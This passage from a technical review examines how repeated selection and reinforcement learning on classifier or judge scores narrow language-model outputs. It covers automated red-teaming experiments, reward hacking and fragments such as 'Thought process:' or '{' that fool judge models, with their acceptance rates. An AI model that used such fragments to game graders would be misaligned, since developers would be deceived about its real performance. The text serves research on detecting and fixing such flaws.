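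The formula also implies that selection needs variety to make progress, because the guaranteed gain is proportional to the variance. Xiong and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained only on correct mathematics solutions. Their refined selection method improved faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed noticeably once entropy had settled at a low level, and GRPO overtook it.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on a generator of small images in ten classes, such as airplanes. In each round, they generated 50,000 images, kept 2,500 by simulated choices, and retrained the generator on them. When the score was a classifier's probability for "airplane", the outputs collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds, as expected. In another test, the score was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it thought most likely. This score has no built-in preference for any class, but the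 classifier, which had a test accuracy of 92.4%, was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became more and more unequal. A favoured class is the image counterpart of a trigger fragment, although the effect occurs even if nobody considers that class an error.

Mixing in data from outside the loop limits the damage. Let each training set contain λ parts selected outputs for every one part reference data, which can be real data or samples from the starting model. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if λ is below 1/(K − 1), the divergence from the reference data never exceeds

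−log(1 − λ(K − 1))

The condition means that selected outputs must make up less than 1/K of the training set. With K = 4 and one part selected outputs to six parts reference data, the bound is 0.69 nats, so no output can become more than twice as likely as in the reference data. For example, "pure joy" could rise from 0.5% to at most 1%.

Protection is much weaker when selected data makes up a larger share of the training set. In the film example with constant pass rates, if the training set were half selected reviews and half reviews from the original model, the phrase would reach 10%, 42% and 49% over three rounds and then level off. In the image experiment, however, with one part selected images to two parts real ones, the classes stayed roughly equal while the average score still rose.

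The theory assumes a fixed score, which fits a developer who uses the same classifier throughout. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) instead allows users' preferences to change along with the model. It identifies diversity collapse and drifting preferences as risks, again finds that real data stabilise the loop, and adds tests on news text written by GPT-2.

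### The questions about being invisible

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the closest early experiment with text. The goal was to find questions that made a chatbot give offensive replies, so that its developers could fix the problem before release. Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, wrote the questions, and the same model with a different prompt acted as the chatbot and answered them. A 1.4-billion-parameter classifier then judged whether each reply was offensive.

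Before any fine-tuning, the question writer produced 500,000 different questions, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) led to a reply that the classifier labeled offensive. Perez and colleagues fine-tuned the question writer on 90% of these questions and used the rest for validation. They trained for only one pass through the data, to preserve diversity and avoid overfitting.

They then trained the fine-tuned model further by reinforcement learning, with the classifier's judgement as the reward and a KL penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. They tried three penalty strengths. They measured diversity by the percentage of different 3-grams (distinct-3) and by Self-BLEU, which rises as the questions become more alike.

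| Source of the questions | Replies classified as offensive | Different 3-grams | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.7% | 70.5% | 42.3 |
| Starting model with successful questions in its prompt | 7.7% | 66.8% | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuned on successful questions | 8.7% | 61.6% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.4 | 13.9% | 60.5% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.35 | 27.7% | 33.3% | 79.3 |
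| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.3 | 42.3% | 23.3% | 84.4 |
| Human writers trying to provoke a chatbot | 11.7% | 69.1% | 48.5 |

One round of selection and fine-tuning reduced diversity relatively little. The share of different 3-grams fell by about nine percentage points, and measured by Self-BLEU, the questions were still nearly as varied as human-written ones. Reinforcement learning with the strongest KL penalty lowered the share by only about one point more, but reducing the KL weight from 0.4 to 0.35 nearly halved it.

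The comparison does not show that fine-tuning is inherently safer than reinforcement learning. Perez and colleagues made a single, gentle pass over the data and did not repeat the selection, and the success rate rose only to 8.7%. The small rise may also be partly due to chance, because the chatbot drew its replies at random and many questions that succeeded once would fail if asked again. Selection here therefore resembles the random choices in Ferbach and colleagues' theory more than a fixed threshold on a text. A question has roughly the same chance of success in each round, so repeated rounds would keep favouring the same kinds of question.

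In the run with the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" The low 3-gram diversity, 23.3%, means that the questions also shared much of their sentence structure, since questions can share one word without sharing any 3-grams. Some samples contained the word but made no sense, such as "If you can be invisible and be invisible, would you be invincible?"

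Some of the starting model's 18,444 successes were already questions of this type. Training made this existing pattern much more common, as the mathematics of selection would predict. Perez and colleagues do not report how often the word appeared in the starting model's questions, so its growth cannot be compared with the formula.

The word "invisible" may have worked for a legitimate reason, rather than as a trigger fragment. When asked about superpowers, the chatbot said that invisibility would be useful for spying on people, and Perez and colleagues count stated desires like this among its real faults. If questions about invisibility do elicit offensive replies, the classifier rewarded those questions correctly, and the question-writing model had converged on one reliable way to elicit such replies.

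The classifier could also have been wrong. It may have been oversensitive to talk of spying, or the question itself may have affected the score, since the classifier read the conversation so far along with the reply. It was 84.5% accurate on held-out data and had at least one known bias. In its training conversations, people who were trying to provoke a chatbot always spoke first, so it learned to associate offensive language with odd-numbered turns. When Perez and colleagues used it to rate the questions themselves, adding a "Hello" turn before them cut the number it classified as offensive by a factor of 3.5. This position bias would not have inflated the scores of the chatbot's replies, so it does not explain "invisible". The experiment is good evidence that training on a classifier's score can make outputs converge on a fragment, but it does not establish that the score was wrong.

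### Collapse and classifier error can occur separately

Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, ran similar experiments with reinforcement learning alone. They trained a small model, GPT-2 Large, to write prompts that would make another model produce toxic text. The reward combined a classifier's score with a variety term that was higher when the prompts in a batch were further apart in meaning. When they used this reward, a separate classifier labelled 31% of the resulting texts toxic, compared with less than 1% of the target model's ordinary output.

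When the reward lacked the variety term, the prompts consisted almost entirely of "would you would you would you", and the separate classifier rated none of the resulting texts as toxic. In another experiment, on false statements, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical when the term was missing.

The "would you" prompts show an extreme loss of diversity, but their cause is unclear. They might have earned high scores from the classifiers used in training, which would be reward hacking, or they might have resulted from unstable training that never raised the score. A toxicity rate of zero on a different classifier is consistent with both explanations.

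Classifier error is clearer in the experiment on false statements. One set of classifiers had learned from CREAK, a dataset of claims labelled true or false. These classifiers labelled 61% of the target model's ordinary sentences as false, and 95% of its texts after the training against them. But Casper and colleagues found no tendency for these texts to be untrue. Most were violent or abusive and made no claim that could be true or false. The classifiers had seen no examples of such text in their training data but still had to label it true or false.

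This happened even though the reward included the variety term. Casper and colleagues print ten prompts as random examples, and all ten still begin with the word "man". They did not test whether the word itself raised the score. When they collected labels for the target model's own sentences and added a third label, "neither", the new prompts led to political statements that looked much more like misinformation.

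A flawed score and a loss of variety are therefore separate problems. A model can converge on one phrase because the phrase works, which may be what happened with "invisible". It can also exploit a classifier's mistakes with texts that are not all the same.

### Diversity can rise before it falls

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tracks the loss of diversity during training. Tava used reinforcement learning to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to get harmful answers from a smaller model, while training the smaller model to refuse. A classifier judged each attempt, and the Qwen model received a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with a small KL penalty. After each update, the Qwen model wrote eight prompts for each of 26 test topics, and Tava measured the average embedding distance between prompts on the same topic.

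After 24 updates, the three runs retained 63%, 61% and 63% of their original diversity. Near-duplicates rose from at most 4.5% of pairs to between 13% and 21%. Success rates also rose.

Diversity declined unevenly. In one run it was 41% above its starting level after the first update and stayed above that level for eight updates. In another it was 66% higher after the second update. A developer who checked only the first few updates would have concluded that training was making the prompts more varied. Later values also fluctuated. One run recovered from 66% to 83% of its original diversity within two updates before falling again.

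Some of the measured decline came from longer prompts. Prompts roughly doubled in length in two runs, and longer prompts were closer together in embedding distance even before training. Comparing prompts of similar length gave 71%, 68% and 72%, a smaller but still clear loss. The runs also narrowed in different ways. Tava sorted the successful prompts into broad categories, and one category accounted for 79% of them at the end of one run but only 32% at the end of another, although the two runs had lost almost the same amount of diversity.

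No comparison run used a different reward, and no one labelled the prompts by hand. Tava notes that the classifier's own preferences may have contributed to the shift between categories. The results therefore describe well how diversity changes during reinforcement learning, but they cannot show that a flaw in the score caused the loss. Tava also looked at interim results before deciding when to stop, so the figures are somewhat less certain than their close agreement suggests.

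### Repeated selection in chat models

Two 2023 studies of repeated selection and fine-tuning on 7-billion-parameter Llama models seem at first to disagree. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) applied best-of-n with a reward model, took one training step on the kept replies, and repeated the process with the updated model. They measured diversity by how much the wording of pairs of replies overlapped, using a translation metric called METEOR.

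Without a KL penalty, the model reached the highest scores but ended up writing very similar replies. With a penalty of 0.35, the scores were slightly lower and the similarity between replies hardly changed. This is direct evidence that many rounds of selection and fine-tuning can cause a collapse in diversity, even without reinforcement learning. The comparison rests on two training runs, though Mukobi and colleagues found a consistent pattern across a range of penalties, with five random seeds for each. A model already trained to follow instructions kept its diversity over a wider range of penalties than the raw Llama model.

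The penalty in SuperHF has a simple interpretation. Its training cost is

KL(q ‖ p_θ) + β × KL(p₀ ‖ p_θ)

where q is the distribution of the kept replies and p₀ the starting model. The distribution that minimises this cost is a mixture, (q + β p₀) ÷ (1 + β), so the penalty has the same effect as adding the starting model's own outputs to the training data. With β = 0.35, the starting model makes up 26% of the mixture. A phrase that appeared in every kept reply could still reach 74% of the model's outputs. The penalty may have preserved diversity in practice partly because it slowed the early rounds, before any phrase had become common enough to dominate.

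Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, found no general collapse even without a penalty. In each round they used a reward model to select the best of K replies to each of 2,048 prompts, then trained the model on the selected replies for two epochs. They repeated this until the reward score stopped rising, which took 10 to 18 rounds. Their starting model had already been fine-tuned on replies that people preferred.

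| Model | Average score | distinct-1 | distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 0.77 | 0.031 | 0.250 |
| K = 8, temperature 0.7 | 2.20 | 0.028 | 0.230 |
| K = 8, temperature 0.85 | 2.18 | 0.029 | 0.237 |
| K = 8, temperature 1.0 | 2.14 | 0.032 | 0.263 |
| K = 32, temperature 1.0 | 2.29 | 0.032 | 0.258 |

Sampling temperature affected distinct-2 more than the strictness of selection did. At a temperature of 1, distinct-2 ended slightly above its starting value, while at 0.7 it ended clearly below. At 0.85, increasing K from 8 to 32 raised distinct-2 from 0.237 to 0.245, although a simple account of selection would predict a fall. Changing the strength of the KL penalty made almost no difference.

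Low temperatures reduce variety even without the classifier. In the film example, "joy" is twice as likely as "chaos" after "the last half hour is pure". Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 raises the ratio from 2 to 2.7. A model that learns to match those samples starts with a ratio of 2.7, and sampling from it at 0.7 raises the ratio to 4.1. A third round raises it to 7.5.

The RAFT results also show how far real training can be from exact copying. Ten rounds of best-of-32 with exact copying would be equivalent to choosing the best of 32^10 replies, or more than 10^15. But the final model averaged only 2.29, well below the 3.43 that the starting model's replies averaged after a single best-of-32 selection. Different prompts or sampling settings may explain some of the gap, but the model clearly learned much less from each round than the theory assumes. This would slow both the spread of a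 fragment and the improvement in quality.

The two studies differ in their starting models, training schedules and measures of diversity, so it is hard to say why diversity collapsed in only one of them. RAFT's measure is also poor at detecting repeated fragments. The replies averaged about 150 tokens, so a two-word phrase in every one of them would have lowered distinct-2 by less than 0.007, which is less than the differences between temperatures. The results therefore rule out a collapse to near-identical replies, but not the spread of a stock phrase. Mukobi and colleagues found this kind of repetition by reading their models' outputs, which included stock apologies, invented claims to work in technical support, and irrelevant platitudes at the end of each reply.

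## Answers of a few words that a judge model marks as correct

Training a classifier takes thousands of labelled examples, so many developers instead use a judge model, a language model that they prompt or train to grade another model's outputs. In mathematics and science, the judge usually compares each response with a reference answer. A simple program can do this too, but it often rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, gives the example of a program that treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that such programs recognised fewer than 60% of the correct responses in one dataset of free-form answers.

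Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the judge as a function with three inputs:

J(question, reference answer, response) = YES or NO

In reinforcement learning, the judge's YES becomes a reward of 1 and its NO becomes a reward of 0. For selection, the developer would keep the responses that get a YES. Either way, the judge is a classifier that only accepts or rejects. Its false positive rate is the share of wrong responses it accepts. When every response is just a fragment such as "Solution", this rate equals the fragment's pass rate.

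### A training run that ended in "Thought Process:"

Zhao and colleagues came across the problem when a training run collapsed. They were using reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply despite a small KL penalty. Neither change occurred in a run that did not collapse.

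The trained model then answered 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." Thirteen openers of this kind made up more than 99% of the responses. The judge marked about 90% of the responses as correct.

These responses contain no answer, so they cannot have deserved their scores, whereas Perez and colleagues' questions about being invisible may have. The run is therefore a clear case of both reward hacking and diversity collapse.

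### How often the judges accept an empty answer

To see how common the flaw was, Zhao and colleagues tested a range of judges on five sets of questions, using ten responses that contained no answer. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The table gives the false positive rates for "Thought process:" on a set of questions from many subjects and on MATH, a set of school competition problems. The last column gives the highest rate for any of the ten responses on any of the five sets.

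| Judge | Released | "Thought process:", many subjects | "Thought process:", MATH | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2024 | 67.0% | 87.8% | 90.9% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 2024 | 73.0% | 88.7% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 28.9% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-o1 | 2024 | 3.4% | 10.8% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2025 | 0.5% | 23.8% | 57.7% |

Claude 4 accepted a single blank space as the answer to 57.7% of the MATH problems, even though its rate in the first column of results is low. A low rate for one fragment on one set of questions is therefore poor evidence about other fragments or questions. Small changes in wording also affect the rate. On school arithmetic, GPT-4o accepted "Solution" 40.1% of the time and "The solution" 7.6% of the time.

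The judges accepted these short answers even though their prompt included an instruction to output NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete. Ordinary tests of the judges did not reveal this problem either. On 500 real attempts at an answer, Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts agreed with human graders' verdicts at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

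Larger judges were not reliably better. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters combined fairly low false positive rates with good agreement on ordinary answers, but the rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution, ignoring the response. Consistent with this, when they removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate on school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero, although on open-ended reasoning questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

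Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five verdicts had mixed effects. This cut the average rate at which Qwen2.5-72B marked these answers correct on the many-subject test from 51.4% to 5.3%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate on school arithmetic from 12.8% to 87.6%.

### Newer judges

These judges are now several generations old. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested two Qwen models released in 2026 on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B accepted "Thought process:" on 3.2% of the problems, but accepted a lone opening brace, "{", on 84.7%. The newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, came close to passing this test. It accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of the problems and "True" on 0.4%, and rejected every other fragment the researchers tried.

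Neither judge was given the question, and their prompt, from *From Accuracy to Robustness*, included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers such as random strings. Despite both precautions, Qwen3.6 accepted the brace, and the older Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of the problems. Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B without the question, using MATH problems and a differently worded prompt, and it accepted each of the ten responses at most 22.2% of the time. The problems differed as well, but a gap this wide suggests that a developer has to test a judge with the exact prompt that training will use.

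Small specialised judges can do well at rejecting these fragments. xVerify, a half-billion-parameter model trained to check answers, accepted each fragment in Lyu and colleagues' test on at most 0.4% of problems.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that judges that reason at length before giving a verdict train better models than judges that do not reason. With enough training, however, a model as small as Llama-3.1-8B still learned patterns, not necessarily short fragments, that fooled GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI.

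### What selection alone would do: a calculation

All of these training experiments used reinforcement learning. The odds formula, which uses the ratio of pass rates a/b, gives an estimate of what selection and fine-tuning would do with the same judges. For an answer that consists only of "Thought process:", a is the judge's false positive rate, and b depends on how hard the questions are for the model.

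Suppose that 0.5% of a model's responses are a bare "Thought process:", that fine-tuning copies the fragment's share exactly, and that the pass rates stay the same. With the judges' false positive rates on the many-subject test, the fragment's share of the selected set after five rounds would be:

| Judge | a | If 20% of other responses pass | If 50% of other responses pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0% | 68% | 2.1% |
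| LLaMA3-70B | 73.0% | 77% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 3.1% | 0.03% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.5% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The same judge can therefore be dangerous on hard questions but nearly harmless on easy ones. With GPT-4o as the judge, selection would make the opener rarer if more than 28.9% of the other responses passed. On a question the model never solves, an accepted opener may be the only training example.

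Lyu and colleagues found the same dependence on difficulty in reinforcement learning. They trained a small Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, against seven judges and watched for 14 kinds of empty answer. In the main experiment, such answers took hold in 12 runs, all of them on problems that the starting model had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. Early in training, the judges they could fool accepted about a fifth of all responses to those problems and almost two thirds of responses to the easier ones. Their algorithm, GRPO, compares each response with seven others to the same problem. If a share q of the eight passes, each accepted response gets a weight of

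√(7(1 − q) ÷ (8q))

which is about 1.9 for q = 0.2 and 0.7 for q = 0.65. An accepted brace thus pushed the model more than twice as hard on the difficult problems.

Their main result also applies to selection. Before each run, they measured how often the starting model wrote each empty answer (p) and how often the judge accepted it (a). The answer that took hold first had the highest p × a in all 12 runs, but the highest a in only six. The product p × a is also the numerator in the formula for a fragment's share after selection, so the same answer would be the most common fragment in the selected set after one round.

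Only 19 of the starting model's 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 kinds of short answer, and in the control runs none of these became common within 300 training steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the fragments by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with fragments. In the runs with two planted fragments, those that made up 2% of the fine-tuning examples came to make up 1.9% to 2.6% of the model's responses to hard problems, while those planted at 1% reached only 0.4% to 0.7%. The assumption that fine-tuning copies a fragment's share exactly is therefore roughly right for the more common fragments but gives too high a share for the rarer ones.

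One of these runs supplies measured values for the odds formula. The model wrote "{" in 2.46% of its responses and "Thought process:" in 0.66%. Its judge, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted the brace 69% of the time, the opener 86% of the time, and 21% to 22% of the model's responses overall. With those pass rates held fixed and exact copying, repeated selection would give:

| Selected set | "{" | "Thought process:" | Everything else |
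|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 8% | 3% | 89% |
| Round 3 | 41% | 21% | 38% |
| Round 6 | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| Round 10 | 29% | 71% | almost 0 |

The brace leads at first because the model writes it more often, but the opener overtakes it because the judge accepts the opener more often. The real reinforcement learning run followed the same pattern. The brace took hold at step 40 and the opener at step 50, and by step 300 the opener had replaced the brace. A developer who blocked only the first fragment they found would probably encounter another. When Lyu and colleagues made the judge reject the fragment that had won an earlier run, another took its place, with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

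### Teaching a judge to reject openers

Zhao and colleagues corrected this mistake in their judge by training it on examples of such answers. They started with 160,000 training examples introduced by *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), each containing a question, a reference answer, a response and a verdict. They had GPT-4o-mini answer 20,000 of the questions step by step and kept only the first sentence of each answer. A typical one is just a statement that solving the problem requires finding the sets A and B. They labelled all 20,000 sentences NO, added them to the original examples, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set.

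| Judge | Average false positive rate | Highest rate | Agreement with human graders (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuned on the 160,000 examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuned on all 180,000 | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

The rates cover the ten empty responses on all five tests. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples, although the fine-tuned judges also used a different prompt from the original model. The verdicts in those examples came from Qwen2.5-72B, which itself accepted the ten responses 66.8% of the time on average. The judge trained on its verdicts did much better, probably because they were verdicts on real attempts, where the larger model is mostly right. Adding the 20,000 first sentences then removed most of the remaining wrong acceptances, with almost no loss of agreement with people. A repaired judge with 32 billion parameters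 did slightly worse, with an average rate of 0.8% and a highest rate of 5.4%.

None of the ten test responses appeared in the training data, and the repair worked on punctuation even though the added examples were all sentences. But every test response was an opener or a symbol that gives no result. Zhao and colleagues suggest next studying phrases from the end of an answer, such as a model's claim that it has checked its work. They also did not test a bare claim of success. One of the judges in the study by Lyu and colleagues accepted "Correct. This can be proven by applying the following theorems" on 90% of problems, although the response contains no theorem or result. The test also did not cover full-length solutions that reach a wrong result but contain a phrase that makes the judge more likely to accept them. This kind of fragment would be harder to detect during selection, because the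 outputs would still look like answers.

Gupta and Joshi also point out that the repaired judges were tested on fixed responses, and that no model was trained against them. In another study they review, researchers fine-tuned a judge to reject fragments found by a search, then used it in reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned judge prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused before. But another search found new fragments that the repaired judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

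### Scores for stories

A story has no reference answer, so a judge has to score it against a rubric, a list of criteria such as a coherent plot or believable characters. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write stories by reinforcement learning on such scores. The average score rose almost to its maximum during training, but GPT-5.2's comparisons of these stories with the starting model's showed no consistent improvement.

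The trained model repeated itself more than the starting model, scoring 13.58 on a measure of repeated n-grams, up from 11.51. Its entropy fell to 73% of the starting value. Some stories also contained stray non-English tokens, in one case a string of symbols in the middle of the opening sentence. Motwani and colleagues regard both the repetition and the stray tokens as reward hacking. This is likely, but less certain than for "Thought Process:", because they did not test whether adding a repeated phrase or a stray token to a story raises its score.

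The paper's method replaces the scores with comparisons. The model writes eight stories for a prompt, and a frozen copy of the starting model compares every pair on one criterion at a time. A story's reward for that criterion is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. Training begins with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps, up to 13, with half the weight on the newest. The aim is to move on before the model learns to exploit the current criterion. In a separate test with one criterion at a time, overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined, while the score on the criterion kept rising.

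With this method, the repetition score fell to 7.52, well below the starting model's, and entropy stayed at 93% of its initial value. Three professional annotators preferred the new stories to those from the starting model 70.5% of the time. Both parts of the method seem to help. When the criteria were not added gradually, entropy dropped to 83% within 300 steps, and when scores replaced comparisons, the win rate against the starting model fell from 73.9% to 55.7%. Each model has only one repetition score, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary between runs.

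Motwani and colleagues also tried selection without any training. The model wrote several stories, compared all the pairs itself, and kept the one with the most wins. GPT-5.2 preferred these stories to single samples, more often the more stories there were to choose from. For a choice between two, they prove that the average gain in quality is

gain = μ × ν

where μ is the average difference in quality between two of the model's stories. The factor ν is the judge's chance of picking the better one, minus one half, with more weight on pairs that differ more. If two stories differ by 0.2 on average and the judge picks the better one 60% of the time, selection gains 0.02. If a trigger fragment misleads the judge so often that it picks the worse one 60% of the time, selection loses 0.02.

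## How to tell fragment exploitation from other causes of lost diversity

Distinct-n can fall for reasons other than fragment exploitation (reward hacking through a trigger fragment). The training data may have been narrow to begin with, the sampling software may have reused its random numbers, or the task may have few good answers, so that better outputs are also more alike. The right response depends on the cause. Repairing the classifier will not fix a faulty sampler, and making correct arithmetic answers more varied would bring back mistakes.

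### Narrow training data

Karouzos and colleagues measured how much diversity ordinary training removes. They compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. They measured diversity with EAD, embedding distance, the Vendi Score, and a score for how much two outputs contradict each other. The table shows the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value.

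| Line of models | Fine-tuning | Training on preferences | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Olmo Think models lost most of their diversity when they learned from about 2.3 million answers written by two other models, so selection among Olmo's own outputs cannot explain the loss. The Instruct models learned from a wider range of sources and lost less at that stage. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and recovered some of the diversity Think had lost.

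Quality rose as diversity fell. On school mathematics problems, 56% of the base model's attempts were correct, compared with 93% of the final Think model's. A judge model chose stories by the Think and Instruct models over those by the base model more than 97% of the time, though the Think and Instruct stories were much more alike in meaning.

Some of the lost variety consisted of errors. To estimate how much, Karouzos and colleagues measured the distance between all 16 outputs for a prompt, then between the correct ones only. If diversity also falls among the correct outputs, the model has really narrowed. This narrowing accounted for 83% of the loss on a test of following formatting instructions, 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems and less than 10% on another. How much of a fall in diversity is harmless therefore depends on the task.

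Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that a model's stories became less varied as it fitted its instruction data more closely. More training examples also reduced variety. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but after instruction training the larger models usually wrote less varied ones.

Fine-tuning does not always reduce diversity, however. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured the chance that two answers to the same prompt coincide, and divided the model's value by the value for human answers. On opinion surveys, three of the four models they tested started with ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so they repeated themselves too much. For computer programs, where the measure was similarity of structure, the starting ratios ran from 0.74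 to 1.64. Fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides. They also prove that

|C(model) − C(data)| ≤ √KL

where C is the chance of coinciding and KL is the divergence of the model from the distribution that supplied its training data. A model that fits its data closely must therefore have nearly the same diversity as the data. If a fine-tuned model is far more repetitive than the set it learned from, the developer should look for a cause outside that set, such as the way the software samples.

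### Reused random numbers

Repeated training on a model's own outputs can fill them with a stock phrase even if no classifier favours it. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, had small language models continue the openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, fine-tuned the base model on 2,100 of the continuations, and repeated the process with the resulting model. Their filter removed continuations that were shorter than 20 words or very repetitive internally, without considering meaning or quality labels. Because it checked each text separately, it could not detect a phrase that appeared once in every text.

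The cause was the seed, the number that starts a random number generator. The same seed always produces the same sequence of random numbers. The sampling software, vLLM, draws a random number x for every token in the vocabulary and outputs the token with the largest ratio of probability to x. For a single output this is a correct way to sample. But when a developer gives a whole batch one seed, every prompt gets the same draws at the same position. A token with probability p and draw x then wins in a share of outputs of about

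w = exp(−x(1 − p)/p)

A token with a probability of 10% and a lucky draw of 0.05 is chosen at that position in 64% of outputs. Suppose fine-tuning moves its probability halfway towards that share, to 37%. If the next round uses the same seed, the token gets the same lucky draw and is chosen in 92% of outputs.

Liu and Han separated the effect of sharing draws between prompts from the effect of repeating them in every round. The table shows distinct-4 after three rounds, measured on 800 texts. All runs started at 0.98 or above.

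| Random draws | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by all prompts, repeated every round | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| Shared by all prompts, new every round | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| Separate for each prompt, repeated every round | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Separate for each prompt, new every round | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Only the combination caused a fast collapse. This happened in seven models from five families, and separate seeds prevented it in all seven. In one run, the most common 4-gram appeared in 3% of the texts before training, then in 19%, 72% and 100%. This looks just like a trigger fragment spreading, although the phrase had no meaning that a classifier might have favored. The random draws had placed it about 75 words into two of the first texts.

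The model also learned to produce the phrase. When Liu and Han sampled the collapsed model with separate seeds, 46% of its texts still contained the phrase, so correcting the seed at that point would not repair the model.

Most of these results come from one run per setting, with models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. At a temperature of 0.7, the repeated seed made little difference. Liu and Han also found the same seed-sharing fault in the code of a published project. In one round of its released data, three quarters of the rows were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times each.

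The effects of a faulty sampler and a faulty classifier can also compound. Suppose the classifier accepts reviews containing "pure joy" 47.5 times as often as others. If reused draws raise the share of sampled reviews with the phrase from 0.5% to 3%, the share of selected reviews with it rises from 19% to 59%.

### The case that selection prevents collapse

Other research presents selection as the cure for the decline that comes from training on generated text. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, studied models that learn from generated answers after a verifier has removed some of them. The verifier does the job of the classifier here. Let p be the share of generated answers that are wrong, φ the share of right answers the verifier accepts, and ψ the share of wrong answers it accepts. In a simplified setting with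 unlimited data, they prove that the trained model becomes perfectly accurate if

p < 1 ÷ (1 + ψ/φ)

and learns the opposite of the truth if p is above that value. Rearranging the condition gives pψ < (1 − p)φ, which means that right answers outnumber wrong ones in the selected set. If 80% of the generated answers are wrong, the verifier has to accept right answers more than four times as often as wrong ones.

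The experiments support the general idea. In them, one model learned to compute properties of matrices from a second model's solutions. Without selection, the first model ended up worse than the second, even after training on 10 million solutions. With that much data, a verifier that accepted every good solution and about half of the bad ones was enough to make the first model better than the second.

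They also fine-tuned Llama-2 to summarise news. Selecting its summaries by their word overlap with human summaries gave the best results. Selecting with a fine-tuned Llama-3 did no better than choosing at random, even though Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2. A developer therefore has to measure how well a classifier selects rather than infer it from the classifier's general ability.

These results are compatible with fragment exploitation, because the condition concerns how many errors pass, not whether the accepted outputs share a phrase. In the film-review example, suppose 60% of the reviews with "pure joy" are sincerely positive, and every plain review the classifier accepts is positive too. Only 190 of the 2,465 selected reviews, or 8%, are then bad, so the condition holds easily. But the share of reviews containing the phrase has risen from 0.5% to 19%. If the pass rates stay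 the same for two more rounds, nearly every selected review contains the phrase and about 40% are sarcastic. The condition still holds because positive reviews outnumber the others. Feng and colleagues measured accuracy and word overlap with human summaries, and neither would necessarily reveal this change.

The number of rounds also matters. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, criticise Feng and colleagues' theory for treating errors as independent noise. They analyse repeated rounds in linear regression, with a verifier that accepts data close to its own estimate of the truth. At first, selection reduces random error and the model improves. But each round also moves the model towards the verifier's estimate, and with enough accepted data the model reaches it. This happens sooner with a stricter verifier. If the estimate is slightly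 wrong, the early gains level off and may reverse.

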